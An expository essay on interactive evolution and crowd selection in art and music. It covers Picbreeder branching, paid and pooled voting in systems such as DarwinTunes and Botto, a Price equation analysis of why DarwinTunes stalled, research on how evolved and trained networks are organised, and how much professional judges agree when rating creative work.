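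Errors in the program's estimate of what the user wants can also affect which questions it asks. If every description the language model writes for a hiking icon contains a mountain, the entropy for the main subject is zero and the program never asks about it. The formula treats an answered question as settled, so a careless click shapes all the later questions unless the user notices and corrects it in the list.

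The method assumes that people already have preferences to discover. Some participants seem to have formed theirs while answering. One said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". The question may have helped that person design a better image, but the answer didn't record what they had wanted at the start.

### Paying strangers to choose

Picbreeder avoids fatigue by letting new visitors continue other people's images, but this works only if volunteers enjoy the task. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen instead paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks.

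For each generation, five workers received five cents each to rate the same nine images from one to five. An image's share of the offspring depended on how many workers gave it their highest rating. Lehman and Miikkulainen had first tried averaging the scores, but this favoured images that most people found acceptable over more interesting ones that some loved and others disliked. A run of ten generations needed 50 rating tasks and cost $2.50 in wages.

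Of the 620 workers in the image experiments, 419 did only one task, so most people judged nine images and left. They had little time to get tired and no chance to see what their choices produced. No single person's taste guided the search, so paid selection is useless for tasks such as fitting a hearing aid.

Paid judgements are wasted if workers spend the first few generations sorting through dull random images. One experiment compared runs that started from random images to runs that started from images a program had already evolved by searching for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. Each version ran ten times, and workers rated the best images from the first and last generations. The final images from the runs that started from evolved images scored significantly higher than both their own starting images and the final images from the random runs.

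Lehman and Miikkulainen then used paid selection to check one of the system's design decisions against the ratings of people outside the team. They removed the extra functions, such as waves and bell curves, from the pattern-producing networks that encoded the images, leaving only the S-shaped sigmoid. In ten new runs, the simpler networks produced images that workers found significantly less attractive than the full version's. The difference was modest, with average ratings in this comparison all between about 3 and 3.7 out of 5. It also can't be attributed entirely to paid selection, because each version started from images evolved with its own kind of network.

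In a deliberately dull task, workers rated arrangements of the same four pictures on a page. The pictures began bunched in the top left corner, and the program moved them at random between generations. By the tenth generation, the best layouts were significantly more attractive than those from the first. The poor starting point left plenty of room for improvement, but the result shows that paid selection can work even when the task is not enjoyable.

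The experiments used 2,300 tasks from 726 workers in total, or about $115 in wages. Lehman and Miikkulainen thought the method could eventually grow 100 to 1,000 times larger, which would cost $11,500 to $115,000 at the same rate. They point out that human judgement, unlike computing power, doesn't get cheaper as chips improve.

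## Pooling many votes into one fitness score

Pooled voting combines many people's votes into one fitness score for a shared population. Lehman and Miikkulainen's paid workers steered a search together this way, through their ratings, without ever meeting. Pooling can divide the work among so many people that nobody gets tired, but each voter has little control over what evolves, and somebody has to decide how to count the votes of people who disagree.

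### Sheep and living images

Electric Sheep, created by the artist and programmer Scott Draves, is a screensaver that shows fractal animations called sheep. While a computer is idle, it plays sheep and helps draw new ones. Each computer draws single frames and sends them to a server, which joins them into short films for everyone, according to *“Electric Sheep” by Scott Draves*, an entry in the ISEA Archives. Viewers vote sheep up or down. Popular sheep live longer and have more offspring, according to Reality Sandwich's *New Ways to Dream Electric Sheep*, which puts the number of participants at over 450,000.

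Voting takes almost no effort here, since people can ignore the sheep until one interests them. Many sheep presumably play when nobody is watching, though, so a lack of votes doesn't mean that people disliked them.

Users can also design sheep by hand and add them to the population. Draves (2005), in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, looked at 11 weeks of records and concluded that the system amplified its users' creativity more than it optimised a fitness score. If the flock improves, it may be because somebody designed a good sheep and the votes then spread its genes, so Electric Sheep is weak evidence of what votes alone can achieve.

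The Living Image Project, which ran online from September 2006 to November 2007, showed everyone the same population of images and asked them only to vote. The images were encoded as pattern-producing networks like Picbreeder's. Each person could cast up to 25 votes a day, and after 300 votes the program bred the next generation. Secretan and colleagues report that the project collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. That is only slightly more than the 10 or 20 generations one person can usually manage before tiring.

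Secretan and colleagues blame the slow pace on needing so many people for each selection. Low turnout also contributed, as the project averaged about 20 votes a day, fewer than it allowed a single person to cast. With a threshold of 30 votes instead of 300, the same votes would have been enough for 278 generations, but each choice of parents would have been less reliable.

Secretan and colleagues also point out that voters had no way to coordinate, a problem that faster generations would not have solved. Suppose a blurred shape looks a little like both a bird and a boat. One person working alone can choose the bird and keep selecting for it. But if half the voters see a bird and half see a boat, each half votes for the children that look more like its own idea, and the population may never become either.

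Secretan and colleagues also describe a 2006 system that didn't have to wait for votes in every generation. It combined people's votes into a formula, which an automatic search then used to evolve characters for an interactive story. This reduces the work for voters, but all their input goes towards a single objective.

### DarwinTunes

DarwinTunes was the largest of these experiments with a published, detailed analysis of its evolution. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*. The candidates were computer-generated sound loops about eight seconds long, and each loop's genotype was a small program that determined its notes. The population came from two random loops, whose descendants bred for 100 generations without selection before the public heard any of them.

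Visitors to a website listened to loops drawn at random from the current population and rated each on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to OpenEvo's *Darwin Tunes*, the program averaged each loop's ratings. Loops with higher averages had more offspring, and the worst had none. Crossover and mutation produced the new loops.

A total of 6,931 people steered the music through 2,513 generations. They gave 85,533 ratings, and the program created 50,480 loops, according to Inside Science. That is about 34 ratings per generation, roughly a ninth of what Living Image required, which helps explain why DarwinTunes got so much further. Each listener gave about 12 ratings on average, so fatigue was probably not much of a problem. But each loop received only about 1.7 ratings, so one or two strangers often decided whether it would breed.

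#### Did the music get better?

Ratings given during a run are only relative, so MacCallum and colleagues collected new ratings of loops from different generations. Average appeal rose for about 600 generations, then levelled off short of the estimated peak, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

The researchers also used a computer to measure how clear the chords were, meaning how closely the notes matched chords that a detection program could recognise, and how complex the rhythm was. Both measures rose during the first 600 generations, along with appeal. They stayed low in control populations that evolved without selection by listeners, which shows that the music program did not drift towards clearer chords and more complex rhythms by itself. However, the two properties accounted for only a small part of the loops' appeal.

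The better chords may also have been more familiar ones. According to a commentary in The Conversation, the experiment leaned towards Western popular music because the web audience favoured that style and the researchers chose a chord detector, Chordino, to represent such listeners' biases. A rise in chord clarity therefore shows that the loops moved towards the harmony this audience knew. The commentary suggests repeating the experiment with listeners from other musical cultures. That test would also need a different measure of harmony, or it might count a successful tune in another tradition as a failure.

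The fresh ratings didn't depend on Chordino, so the rise in appeal is real for people like those who took part. Extending this finding to music in general is harder to justify, an objection raised in New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*.

### Why the improvement stopped

Appeal could have levelled off because listeners stopped picking out the better loops, perhaps because the remaining differences were small or people disagreed about them. Or listeners could have kept choosing well while the children of good loops turned out worse than their parents. The Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes between generations, separates these possibilities. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) describes the equation's two parts as selection and everything else.

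For the appeal of a population of loops, the equation can be written as

Δ*M* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × *d*) / *W*

- Δ*M* is the change in average appeal from one generation to the next.
- *z* is the appeal of a particular loop, and *w* is the number of offspring it has.
- *W* is the average number of offspring per loop.
- *d* is the average appeal of a loop's offspring minus the loop's own appeal.
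- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more appealing loops tend to have more offspring.
- E is the average over all the loops in the parents' generation.

The first term gives the change that selection would cause if every child were as appealing as its parent. The second term gives the change caused by differences between children and their parents, counting loops with many offspring more heavily and ignoring those with none.

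Suppose five loops have appeals of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, which average 3. Listeners' ratings give them 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 offspring respectively. For simplicity, each child has one parent. If the children were as appealing as their parents, the new generation would have appeals of 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4. These average 3.4, so selection alone would raise average appeal by 0.4. But suppose mutation makes each child 0.4 less appealing than its parent. The second term is then −0.4, and the average falls back to 3. If this happened in every generation, the music would never improve, even though listeners were choosing sensibly.

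Something like this seems to have happened in DarwinTunes. When MacCallum and colleagues applied the equation to their data, they attributed the stasis mostly to less faithful transmission, meaning that children no longer preserved what made their parents appealing as well as they had before. Disagreement or boredom among the listeners was apparently not the main obstacle. Strangers' ratings could still guide selection after hundreds of generations, which is encouraging for pooled voting, but collecting more ratings might not have helped much.

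The equation doesn't explain why fidelity fell, because mutation and crossover both go into the second term. Chris Adami, who studies evolution in computer programs, offered an explanation in a commentary that the BEACON Center summarises. Clear chords and complex rhythms had become highly correlated in the population, and crossover was probably breaking up the combinations that worked. A child might take its chords from one parent and its rhythm from another, and the two might not fit. Such mixing does more harm to loops that already work than to random ones. If Adami is right, running the same system with gentler crossover should produce a higher plateau, which someone could test.

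MacCallum told Science News, in *The descent of music*, that the team was trying stricter, more realistic sources of variation and wanted to expand to millions of users. He thought they might see "a leap to a new plateau". Given the Price equation results, the new sources of variation look more promising than adding users.

#### Composers don't mutate at random

In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) object to DarwinTunes as a model of how real music develops. The program changed loops rarely and at random, so only listeners' choices gave the evolution a direction. People who pass on a song change it often, and their changes tend to follow their own habits of mind. A singer may smooth out an awkward interval without deciding to, and a composer may rewrite a chorus because it is dull.

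Changes of this kind can make the second term of the Price equation positive. If each child in the example were 0.2 more appealing than its parent, average appeal would rise by 0.6 instead of staying the same. It would rise by 0.2 even if listeners chose at random.

As evidence, Claidière and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned artificial languages passed on by earlier learners. Nobody selected the better languages, but the languages acquired basic properties of real ones because learners reshaped what they passed on. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* (2022), a review of whether changes in the arts build on one another, mentions a similar result for drumming. When people copied drum patterns from one another, their learning biases soon led to rhythms with features common to music around the world.

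Claidière and colleagues accept that selection matters too, and their objection doesn't undermine the main result, that listeners steered random variation towards music they liked. But it limits what we can learn from DarwinTunes about the charts, where the people making the variants are also trying to please listeners. Electric Sheep is closer to the charts because its users can design sheep as well as vote on them.

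### How the counting rule decides what evolves

Even with perfect inheritance, a program has to turn conflicting votes into one score. Suppose two equally large groups of listeners rate three tunes, with these average ratings in each group:

| Tune | First group | Second group | Overall mean | Share of votes for favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 50% |
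| C | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0% |

A program that breeds from the tune with the highest mean score picks C, which is nobody's favourite. A program that counts votes for favourites breeds from A and B and discards C. After a few generations, the two could have very different populations, even though the listeners' tastes were the same for both programs.

Other voting rules give different results. If people give a thumbs-up to any tune they would rate 3 or higher, everyone approves C and half approve each of the other two. If they give it only to tunes they would rate 5, nobody approves C. In pairwise votes, where listeners hear two tunes and choose the better one, every pairing splits evenly because each group prefers a different tune. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns such votes into a strength score for each competitor, would then give all three tunes the same score.

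Secretan and colleagues complain that averaging often produces an image that doesn't necessarily please any of the voters. Lehman and Miikkulainen gave up averaging for much the same reason. But favouring a compromise is sometimes sensible. For music in a waiting room, C may be the best choice, since half the people there would hate either of the others.

Counting favourites doesn't fully solve the problem in a shared population either. If the program crosses A and B, the children may mix features that one group loves with features it hates. Branching avoids this conflict because each user continues a separate copy of an image, so the votes are never combined.

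Averaging also reliably favours the compromise only when each tune has many ratings. Suppose each tune receives a single rating from a randomly chosen listener. A and B each get a 5 half the time, and C can come top only if both get a 1, which has a probability of one in four. With 100 ratings per tune, C comes top about 70% of the time. In DarwinTunes, loops averaged only 1.7 ratings each, so a loop that divided listeners could often breed because someone who liked it had rated it. Having so few votes per loop may therefore have prevented some of the blandness that averaging can cause, but it would also have let through loops that most people disliked.

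### Botto

Botto is an art project that has used pooled votes to choose and sell images since 2021. It is based on an idea by the German artist Mario Klingemann, who called it an "inverse cyborg", a machine augmented by humans (Fortune, 2025). The voters belong to BottoDAO, an online organisation whose members make decisions using a cryptocurrency called $BOTTO.

*Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) describes the original system, in which a program combined random words and sentences into prompts each week and image generators turned these into about 4,000 pictures. A "taste model" trained on earlier votes selected 350 of them. Members then picked one picture from each pair they were shown, and holding more of the cryptocurrency could give their votes more weight. The project auctioned the week's winner as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership.

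Botto uses votes to train its taste model and the program that writes its prompts, rather than breeding pictures from one another as DarwinTunes bred loops. The crowd's choices therefore affect both what Botto makes next and which results people see. The taste model learns mostly from votes on pictures it has already selected, so if it wrongly filters out a whole style, people can't correct the error by voting for that style. To reduce this risk, the system also shows voters some pictures unlike those it predicts they will like.

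#### Votes with money attached

The first version of the project used its auction income to buy $BOTTO and take it out of circulation, in order to raise the value of everyone else's holdings. Klingemann and colleagues say this encouraged members to vote for images that would sell for high prices. A member who loved one picture but expected another to sell for more had a reason to vote for the second. Members also lobbied for their favourites on social media, especially in the last 24 hours, so their votes weren't independent. By the time the 2022 paper appeared, members had changed the payments to reflect different kinds of contribution and to keep some income for running costs.

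The project's total sales had passed $6 million by March 2026, according to *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026). Six works brought in $351,600 at Sotheby's in October 2024, and bids in the weekly auctions of 2025 ranged from about $2,000 to $208,000. BottoDAO had more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 were active. The sales show that collectors will pay for what the process selects, but not that pooled voting selects better pictures than one person would. The project's novelty and publicity may explain much of the price, and there is no similar version of Botto run by a single curator to compare it with.

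#### Two ways of counting the same votes

By 2026, Botto could generate up to 70,000 images a week, according to project documents that Yu and Wohl (2026) cite in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*. Chung and Holland give the same number per day. The taste model still picked 350 for the vote, so on the weekly figure members saw one image in 200, compared with about one in 11 in 2022. The model was therefore doing much more of the selecting before members voted.

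Members now vote with points, which they can earn by committing money to the project, holding a pass or logging in. The points help decide the week's winner, but when the project trains the taste model, it limits the influence of any single voter. Suppose one wealthy member puts 1,000 points on a seascape, while 100 members put five points each on a portrait. The seascape leads by 1,000 points to 500, but the portrait could have more influence on the model. A picture can therefore win the auction slot without having much effect on Botto's later work.

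Outsiders can't check how this works in practice. BottoDAO publishes its votes on project rules, but Yu and Wohl note that the weekly art votes take place in an app where the public can't inspect them. Their account relies on Botto's own documentation, and they suggest that future researchers analyse voting patterns and interview members.

Members have also handed over some decisions entirely. Botto works in 13-week periods, each with a theme. In the last week of recent periods, voting has stopped and the taste model has searched Botto's earlier images for the one most closely related to the 12 works already chosen. The project hasn't fully disclosed how the model scores the images. Members used to choose each theme from Botto's proposals, but Chung and Holland report that in 2026 the system picked a theme, "Collapse Aesthetics", by itself for the first time.

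## Letting each person follow a separate branch

Picbreeder kept every published image, so no user's choice removed anything from the collection. Unlike voters on a shared population, its users never had to agree on one result.

### How an image passes from user to user

Picbreeder opened to the public in August 2007. Users could start from random images or branch, which meant continuing to evolve an image that someone had already published. Secretan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two landscapes. The first took 40 generations to evolve from a random start. When a user branched from it, the program copied its network, filled the screen with mutated versions, and let the user pick parents as usual. After only 14 generations, the user had a different landscape that kept the first one's shoreline and skyline.

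When a user publishes a branch, the site adds the new image to the collection and records its parent. The parent stays unchanged, and anyone can branch from it again. A music program called Faust had already let people branch from one another's songs in the 1990s, but its users had to edit the notes themselves and so needed some musical knowledge.

Long chains of branches could lead to images that nobody had planned. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace a chain that ended in a grey skull, one of the site's best-known pictures. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the skull appeared in generation 74. Nothing about a dish suggests a skull, so Woolley and Stanley infer that users chose the earlier images because they liked them.

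To help visitors find a starting point, the front page showed the top-rated, most branched and best new images. It also showed eight random images, which gave users some chance of finding unpopular work.

### Three years of results

By August 2010, the site held more than 7,500 published images, and 88.1% of them were branches of other images. The sessions that produced them lasted 20 generations on average, which is about the usual limit for one person. The average image had 151 generations behind it, including those in its ancestors' sessions, compared with 25 in the Living Image Project.

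Secretan and colleagues also looked at the 763 top-rated images, which had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Only 15 of them (1.97%) had taken 20 generations or fewer. The researchers conclude that branching let people explore more deeply than they could have alone.

That is good evidence about depth but not about quality, because nearly all the site's images had long ancestries. The top-rated images averaged about 151 generations, the same as images in general. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was 0.088, so generations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

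Noise in the ratings may explain some of that weakness. The average image had only 1.37 ratings, so its score was often one person's opinion. But a measure that didn't use ratings gave much the same result. For images published in July 2009, the number of users who branched from an image over the following year had a correlation of −0.02 with its number of generations.

Participation was also very uneven. The site had received over 85,000 visits but had about 500 registered users, and most visitors evolved nothing. Ten users published more than half of the top-rated images. One person published over 2,500 images, about a third of the collection, and the researchers contributed another 827. The collection is therefore stronger evidence of what a few enthusiasts can do with branching than of what a large crowd would do.

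### Why unpopular images were worth keeping

Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 children that were also top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images overall. Good images might make better parents, but the extra attention that top-rated images received could account for most of the difference. They were advertised on the front page, and about four times as many users branched from them (1.09 on average, against 0.27).

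Even so, most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. The averages imply that roughly 280 of the 763 did, while roughly 400 had parents outside the category and the rest started from random images. Any one image outside the category was unlikely to have a top-rated child, but there were about nine times as many of these images as top-rated ones, so together they produced more top-rated children.

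If Picbreeder had deleted every image outside its top-rated category, it would have lost the parents of about half its most successful images. Systems with a shared population make a similar cut in every generation, when they discard the candidates with the fewest votes. Many of Picbreeder's images ranked low because few people had rated them, not because people disliked them. An image needed three ratings to qualify as top-rated, and most had one or none.

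### Trying to evolve the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley tested whether an automatic search could rediscover Picbreeder's images when given the finished pictures as targets. They chose six, ranging from a simple pattern drawn by a random first-generation network to a butterfly and the skull. They kept Picbreeder's pattern-producing networks and its evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, but replaced the user with a formula that measured how closely each candidate matched the target.

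The formula compared the brightness of every point, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If one of these features had the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference between them was

*d* = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

A candidate's fitness was 1 minus the square of its average *d*. A perfect copy scored 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.75 as a success, which required an average *d* below 0.5. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates in each generation.

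| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

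With 15 images on each screen, the skull's 74 generations amount to about 1,100 images. Each failed attempt to re-evolve it tested 4.5 million.

The history of the eye suggests why. One user bred the original, and for about the first seven generations they chose images that looked nothing like an eye. A search using the formula would have given those images low scores and bred from others. In the one successful run, the intermediate images did resemble the target, and the search took about 400 times as many generations as the user did.

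### The argument against fixed objectives

Woolley and Stanley conclude that resemblance to a goal is a poor guide whenever the steps towards the goal don't resemble it. They argue that a more accurate formula wouldn't help, because it would penalise the useful early images even more. A search with no fixed goal can keep an image because it is interesting now, and somebody may later find a use for it. Novelty search automates a similar idea by rewarding candidates for differing from earlier ones.

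The comparison between the two searches is uneven, though, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. Nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed that particular skull, and Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible for a person to re-evolve it from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that particular pictures are hard to find on purpose, for people as well as algorithms. It supports open exploration only if we judge a search by whether it keeps producing pictures that somebody values, as Woolley and Stanley propose.

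The failures also depend on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, did better at re-evolving Picbreeder images. The paper adds that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. A method that can adjust every weight at once can therefore draw the skull even with a fixed objective.

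Woolley and Stanley's second argument concerns the networks that did succeed. On average, the networks for the re-evolved crescents had more than three times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley suggest that rewarding resemblance leads evolution to fix one part of the picture at a time, adding structure for each part, instead of finding a simple rule for the whole.

The settings of the automatic search may have produced the extra structure regardless of the objective. In their results, the best networks from the automatic runs were all about the same size, typically around 20 functions and 25 connections, whether the target was the simple pattern or the skull. Running the search with randomly chosen parents would have shown whether the extra structure came from the objective.

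### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the structure of two networks that draw the same Picbreeder skull. They rearranged the original network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. Then they gave a network with the same layers new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the right colour at every point. The two skulls look identical, so any difference between the networks lies in how they produce the picture.

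Kumar and colleagues inspected the networks by drawing each neuron's values across all points of the image as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry is missing until the final output.

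They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately when one computation could serve both, and entangled because a change to one feature also changes others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

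The researchers answered several obvious objections. They chose which examples of weight changes to print, but they published the complete set. They also tried combinations of neurons and changes to many weights at once, in case the trained network was well organised in a way that drawing single neurons would miss, and still found disorder. The disorder also appeared in networks built from a more standard type of neuron.

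Kumar and colleagues suggest more broadly that large AI models may have the same fault, which could limit their ability to generalise or create. The evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had a separate method for each. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether it had one method for adding or just more separate ones that worked. So neither correct nor incorrect answers can settle whether the hypothesis is true.

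#### Does the organisation matter?

If two networks draw the same skull, the difference between them matters only when someone wants to change the skull. Lehman and Stanley tested what happens when a network learns something new about part of a picture in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

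Their simplest case is the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some networks by hand so that one weight controls the slope on both sides, and trained others in the usual way. They then trained both kinds on the right-hand side only, repeatedly making the V steeper and then returning it to the original. When one weight controls both slopes, the left side changes with the right and returns with it. In an ordinary network, training on the right can damage the left, and the damage isn't corrected because the left side gets no training.

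They used the same procedure on Picbreeder images, for example by training on part of the picture and checking whether the rest stayed intact. In both tests, the well-organised networks forgot substantially less. Training new networks to copy the organisation of the better ones also reduced forgetting, so a network doesn't have to be bred by people to gain this benefit.

The result applies only to changes that suit the network. A lopsided change, or too large a step, can break a well-organised network too. The researchers chose variations that the well-organised networks could already make easily, such as opening the skull's mouth. This is a reasonable way to test the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often useful new lessons would suit the network.

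### Where the difference comes from

Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in several ways at once. People chose the parents, the networks started small and grew, and we know about only the images that somebody decided to publish.

#### The choosers

Users' choices could organise a network even though users never saw inside it. When most of an image's children are garbled, the user has little to select, so that line tends to end. Children that vary in sensible ways give the user more to choose from, and over many generations this favours networks that still produce sensible images after a random change to a weight. Kumar and colleagues also point out that users tended to pick symmetrical images early, so the skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull.

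This account also suggests a limit to the comparison, because some of the Picbreeder network's resilience might come from breeding by mutation, regardless of who or what did the selecting. Picbreeder's networks had gone through dozens of generations of random mutation, and changing one weight at a time is much the same kind of disturbance. Gradient descent never exposed the trained network to that kind of disturbance.

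Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in place of human users. The models chose, branched from, rated and published images. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. In the standard setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to the same few images and published dozens of near copies. The human archive scored higher on range of recognisable objects, visual variety and variety of meanings.

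Random choices achieved almost the same visual variety as the model's (0.612 against 0.614, with 0.681 for people), so the scores need careful interpretation. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised its variety of meanings to 0.734, slightly above the human 0.730, but between 10% and 20% of those archives consisted of noisy patterns that people couldn't interpret. The encoding and branching were much the same as on the original site, so the experiment suggests that the choosers strongly affect which pictures a branching system finds. Its scores describe the pictures and their family trees, and give little evidence about whether people also produce better-organised networks.

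#### The growing network

As a network grows, its early features can shape later ones, because new nodes build on what is already there. Growth also produces a distinctive wiring pattern, with far fewer connections than a standard layered network. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by researchers who were not involved in the 2025 study, tested the wiring on its own. They kept a Picbreeder network's wiring but replaced its weights with random ones, then trained it by gradient descent. Its neurons became partly organised, and many of their patterns were symmetrical.

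So the wiring explains some of the difference without any further human choice, although users' choices had helped to produce that wiring. Do and colleagues then got similar organisation without reusing that wiring. They trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns nearly matched another's, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard methods of pruning to the same size didn't work, so having few connections isn't enough. The number of layers also had to suit each picture.

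They scored a network by changing each weight and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. This test is looser than looking for a mouth that opens smoothly, because a weight that barely affects the picture would also pass.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, used neither human choice nor growth during training, though they kept the layout of the Picbreeder butterfly's network. They trained that network by gradient descent together with a second one, which squeezes each neuron's picture down to two numbers and then tries to redraw it. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones. The main network was trained to reduce

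error in the butterfly + λ × error in the redrawn patterns

where λ sets how much regularity counts. It started at zero, so that the network could begin learning the butterfly first, and later rose to 0.1. To stop the second network from simply learning to redraw the mess, the researchers updated it using only the quarter of each pattern that it already redrew best.

The resulting butterfly was nearly identical to one from ordinary training, but the patterns inside were visibly more regular. The result, from a paper Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, weakens the 2025 study's suggestion that good organisation might require open-ended search. It doesn't show that people were irrelevant on Picbreeder, because the researchers knew from Picbreeder what kind of regularity to reward. They adjusted the settings by trial and error and judged the butterfly's patterns by eye. Their numerical evidence comes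 from a different task, division with remainders, where a version of the method let a language-model-style network generalise in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

#### The published images

Selective publication can't explain the difference by itself, because the trained network draws the same skull, so both pictures are equally worth publishing. But selective publication could still make Picbreeder's networks seem better organised than they usually are. The skull and the butterfly are celebrated successes with long ancestries, and the site's statistics leave out sessions that users abandoned because they didn't like the results. Those sessions may have contained many networks as tangled as the trained one.

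Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and others which found that well-separated features were common in Picbreeder networks, so the skull is probably not unusual in this respect. Picbreeder kept every generation of each published session, including thousands of images that users passed over. For a stronger test, researchers could draw images at random from everything the site stored, train a new network to produce each one, and compare it with the evolved network.

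## Whose judgement a creative vote records

Picbreeder's users could disagree freely because each followed a separate branch. Votes that grade creative work usually go into a single total, which can hide a lot of disagreement. If 55 out of 100 people choose the first of two posters, nearly all 100 may have been guessing, or two groups may hold firm, opposite views.

### Measuring disagreement

Two people who choose between two posters at random will agree half the time. Researchers therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is kappa:

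κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and *C* is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree in 75% of cases and would agree in 50% by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to ratings from any number of judges, and can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Kendall's *W* measures how similarly judges rank the same items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

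A low value can have several causes. Some judges may be clicking without looking. The question may be unclear, so that when judges are asked to pick the "better" logo, one thinks about legibility and another about style. The outputs may be so similar that nobody has a real preference. Or the judges may have different tastes.

Asking the same people again helps to separate these causes. Suppose judges see the same pairs a few weeks later, with left and right swapped, and repeat 90% of their earlier choices, but any two judges agree on only 55% of pairs. Carelessness and indifference can't explain the disagreement, because both would make choices hard to repeat. If judges repeat only 58% of their choices, they have little stable taste to measure. A researcher can also test whether judges understood the question differently by splitting it into narrower ones, such as which logo is easier to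 read and which has the more attractive style. If agreement rises on both, they probably did.

### When professional designers disagree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement among creative professionals often reflects taste and that AI researchers are wrong to treat it as noise. They collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 professionals in 13 countries on landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The prompts covered three stages of a project: early ideas, mock-ups and final corrections. Four AI models responded to each prompt, and a judge compared all six pairs of outputs, choosing the better one in each. Judges also rated every output from 1 to 5 for usability, visual appeal and how well it followed the prompt, and explained their choices in writing.

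Judges agreed most about things they could check, such as illegible text or a muddled layout, and less about visual appeal, where they differed over aesthetic direction and how risky a concept should be. For advertising images, agreement (Kendall's *W*) rose from 0.345 at the ideas stage to 0.549 at the final stage, while typography's share of the themes in judges' comments rose from 3% to about 34%. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 to 0.333. By the final stage all four models were producing pages that worked, and judges increasingly explained their choices as personal preference.

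This fits the idea that professionals share standards of competence and differ in taste once a work meets them. For the landing pages, another possible explanation is that some judges had no strong preference, since the four models' average ratings at the final stage all lay between about 3.9 and 4.4. Each judge compared each pair only once, so we can't test whether they would repeat their choices. Their six choices still allow a partial check, because a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is being inconsistent. Someone choosing at random would avoid any such contradiction in 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers, or 37.5% of the time. If judges were consistent much more often than that, we could rule out random clicking.

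Hopkins and colleagues measure agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They give a value for each model at each stage, and the 60 values range from −0.134 to 0.770, with a median of about 0.14. Alpha can be close to zero even when everyone likes a model's pages, because judges have little variation to agree about if the pages are all about equally good. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an alpha of −0.060 for its first landing pages but won 80% of its comparisons. The tables don't break agreement down by rating scale, so they don't show how much more judges agreed about following the prompt than about visual appeal.

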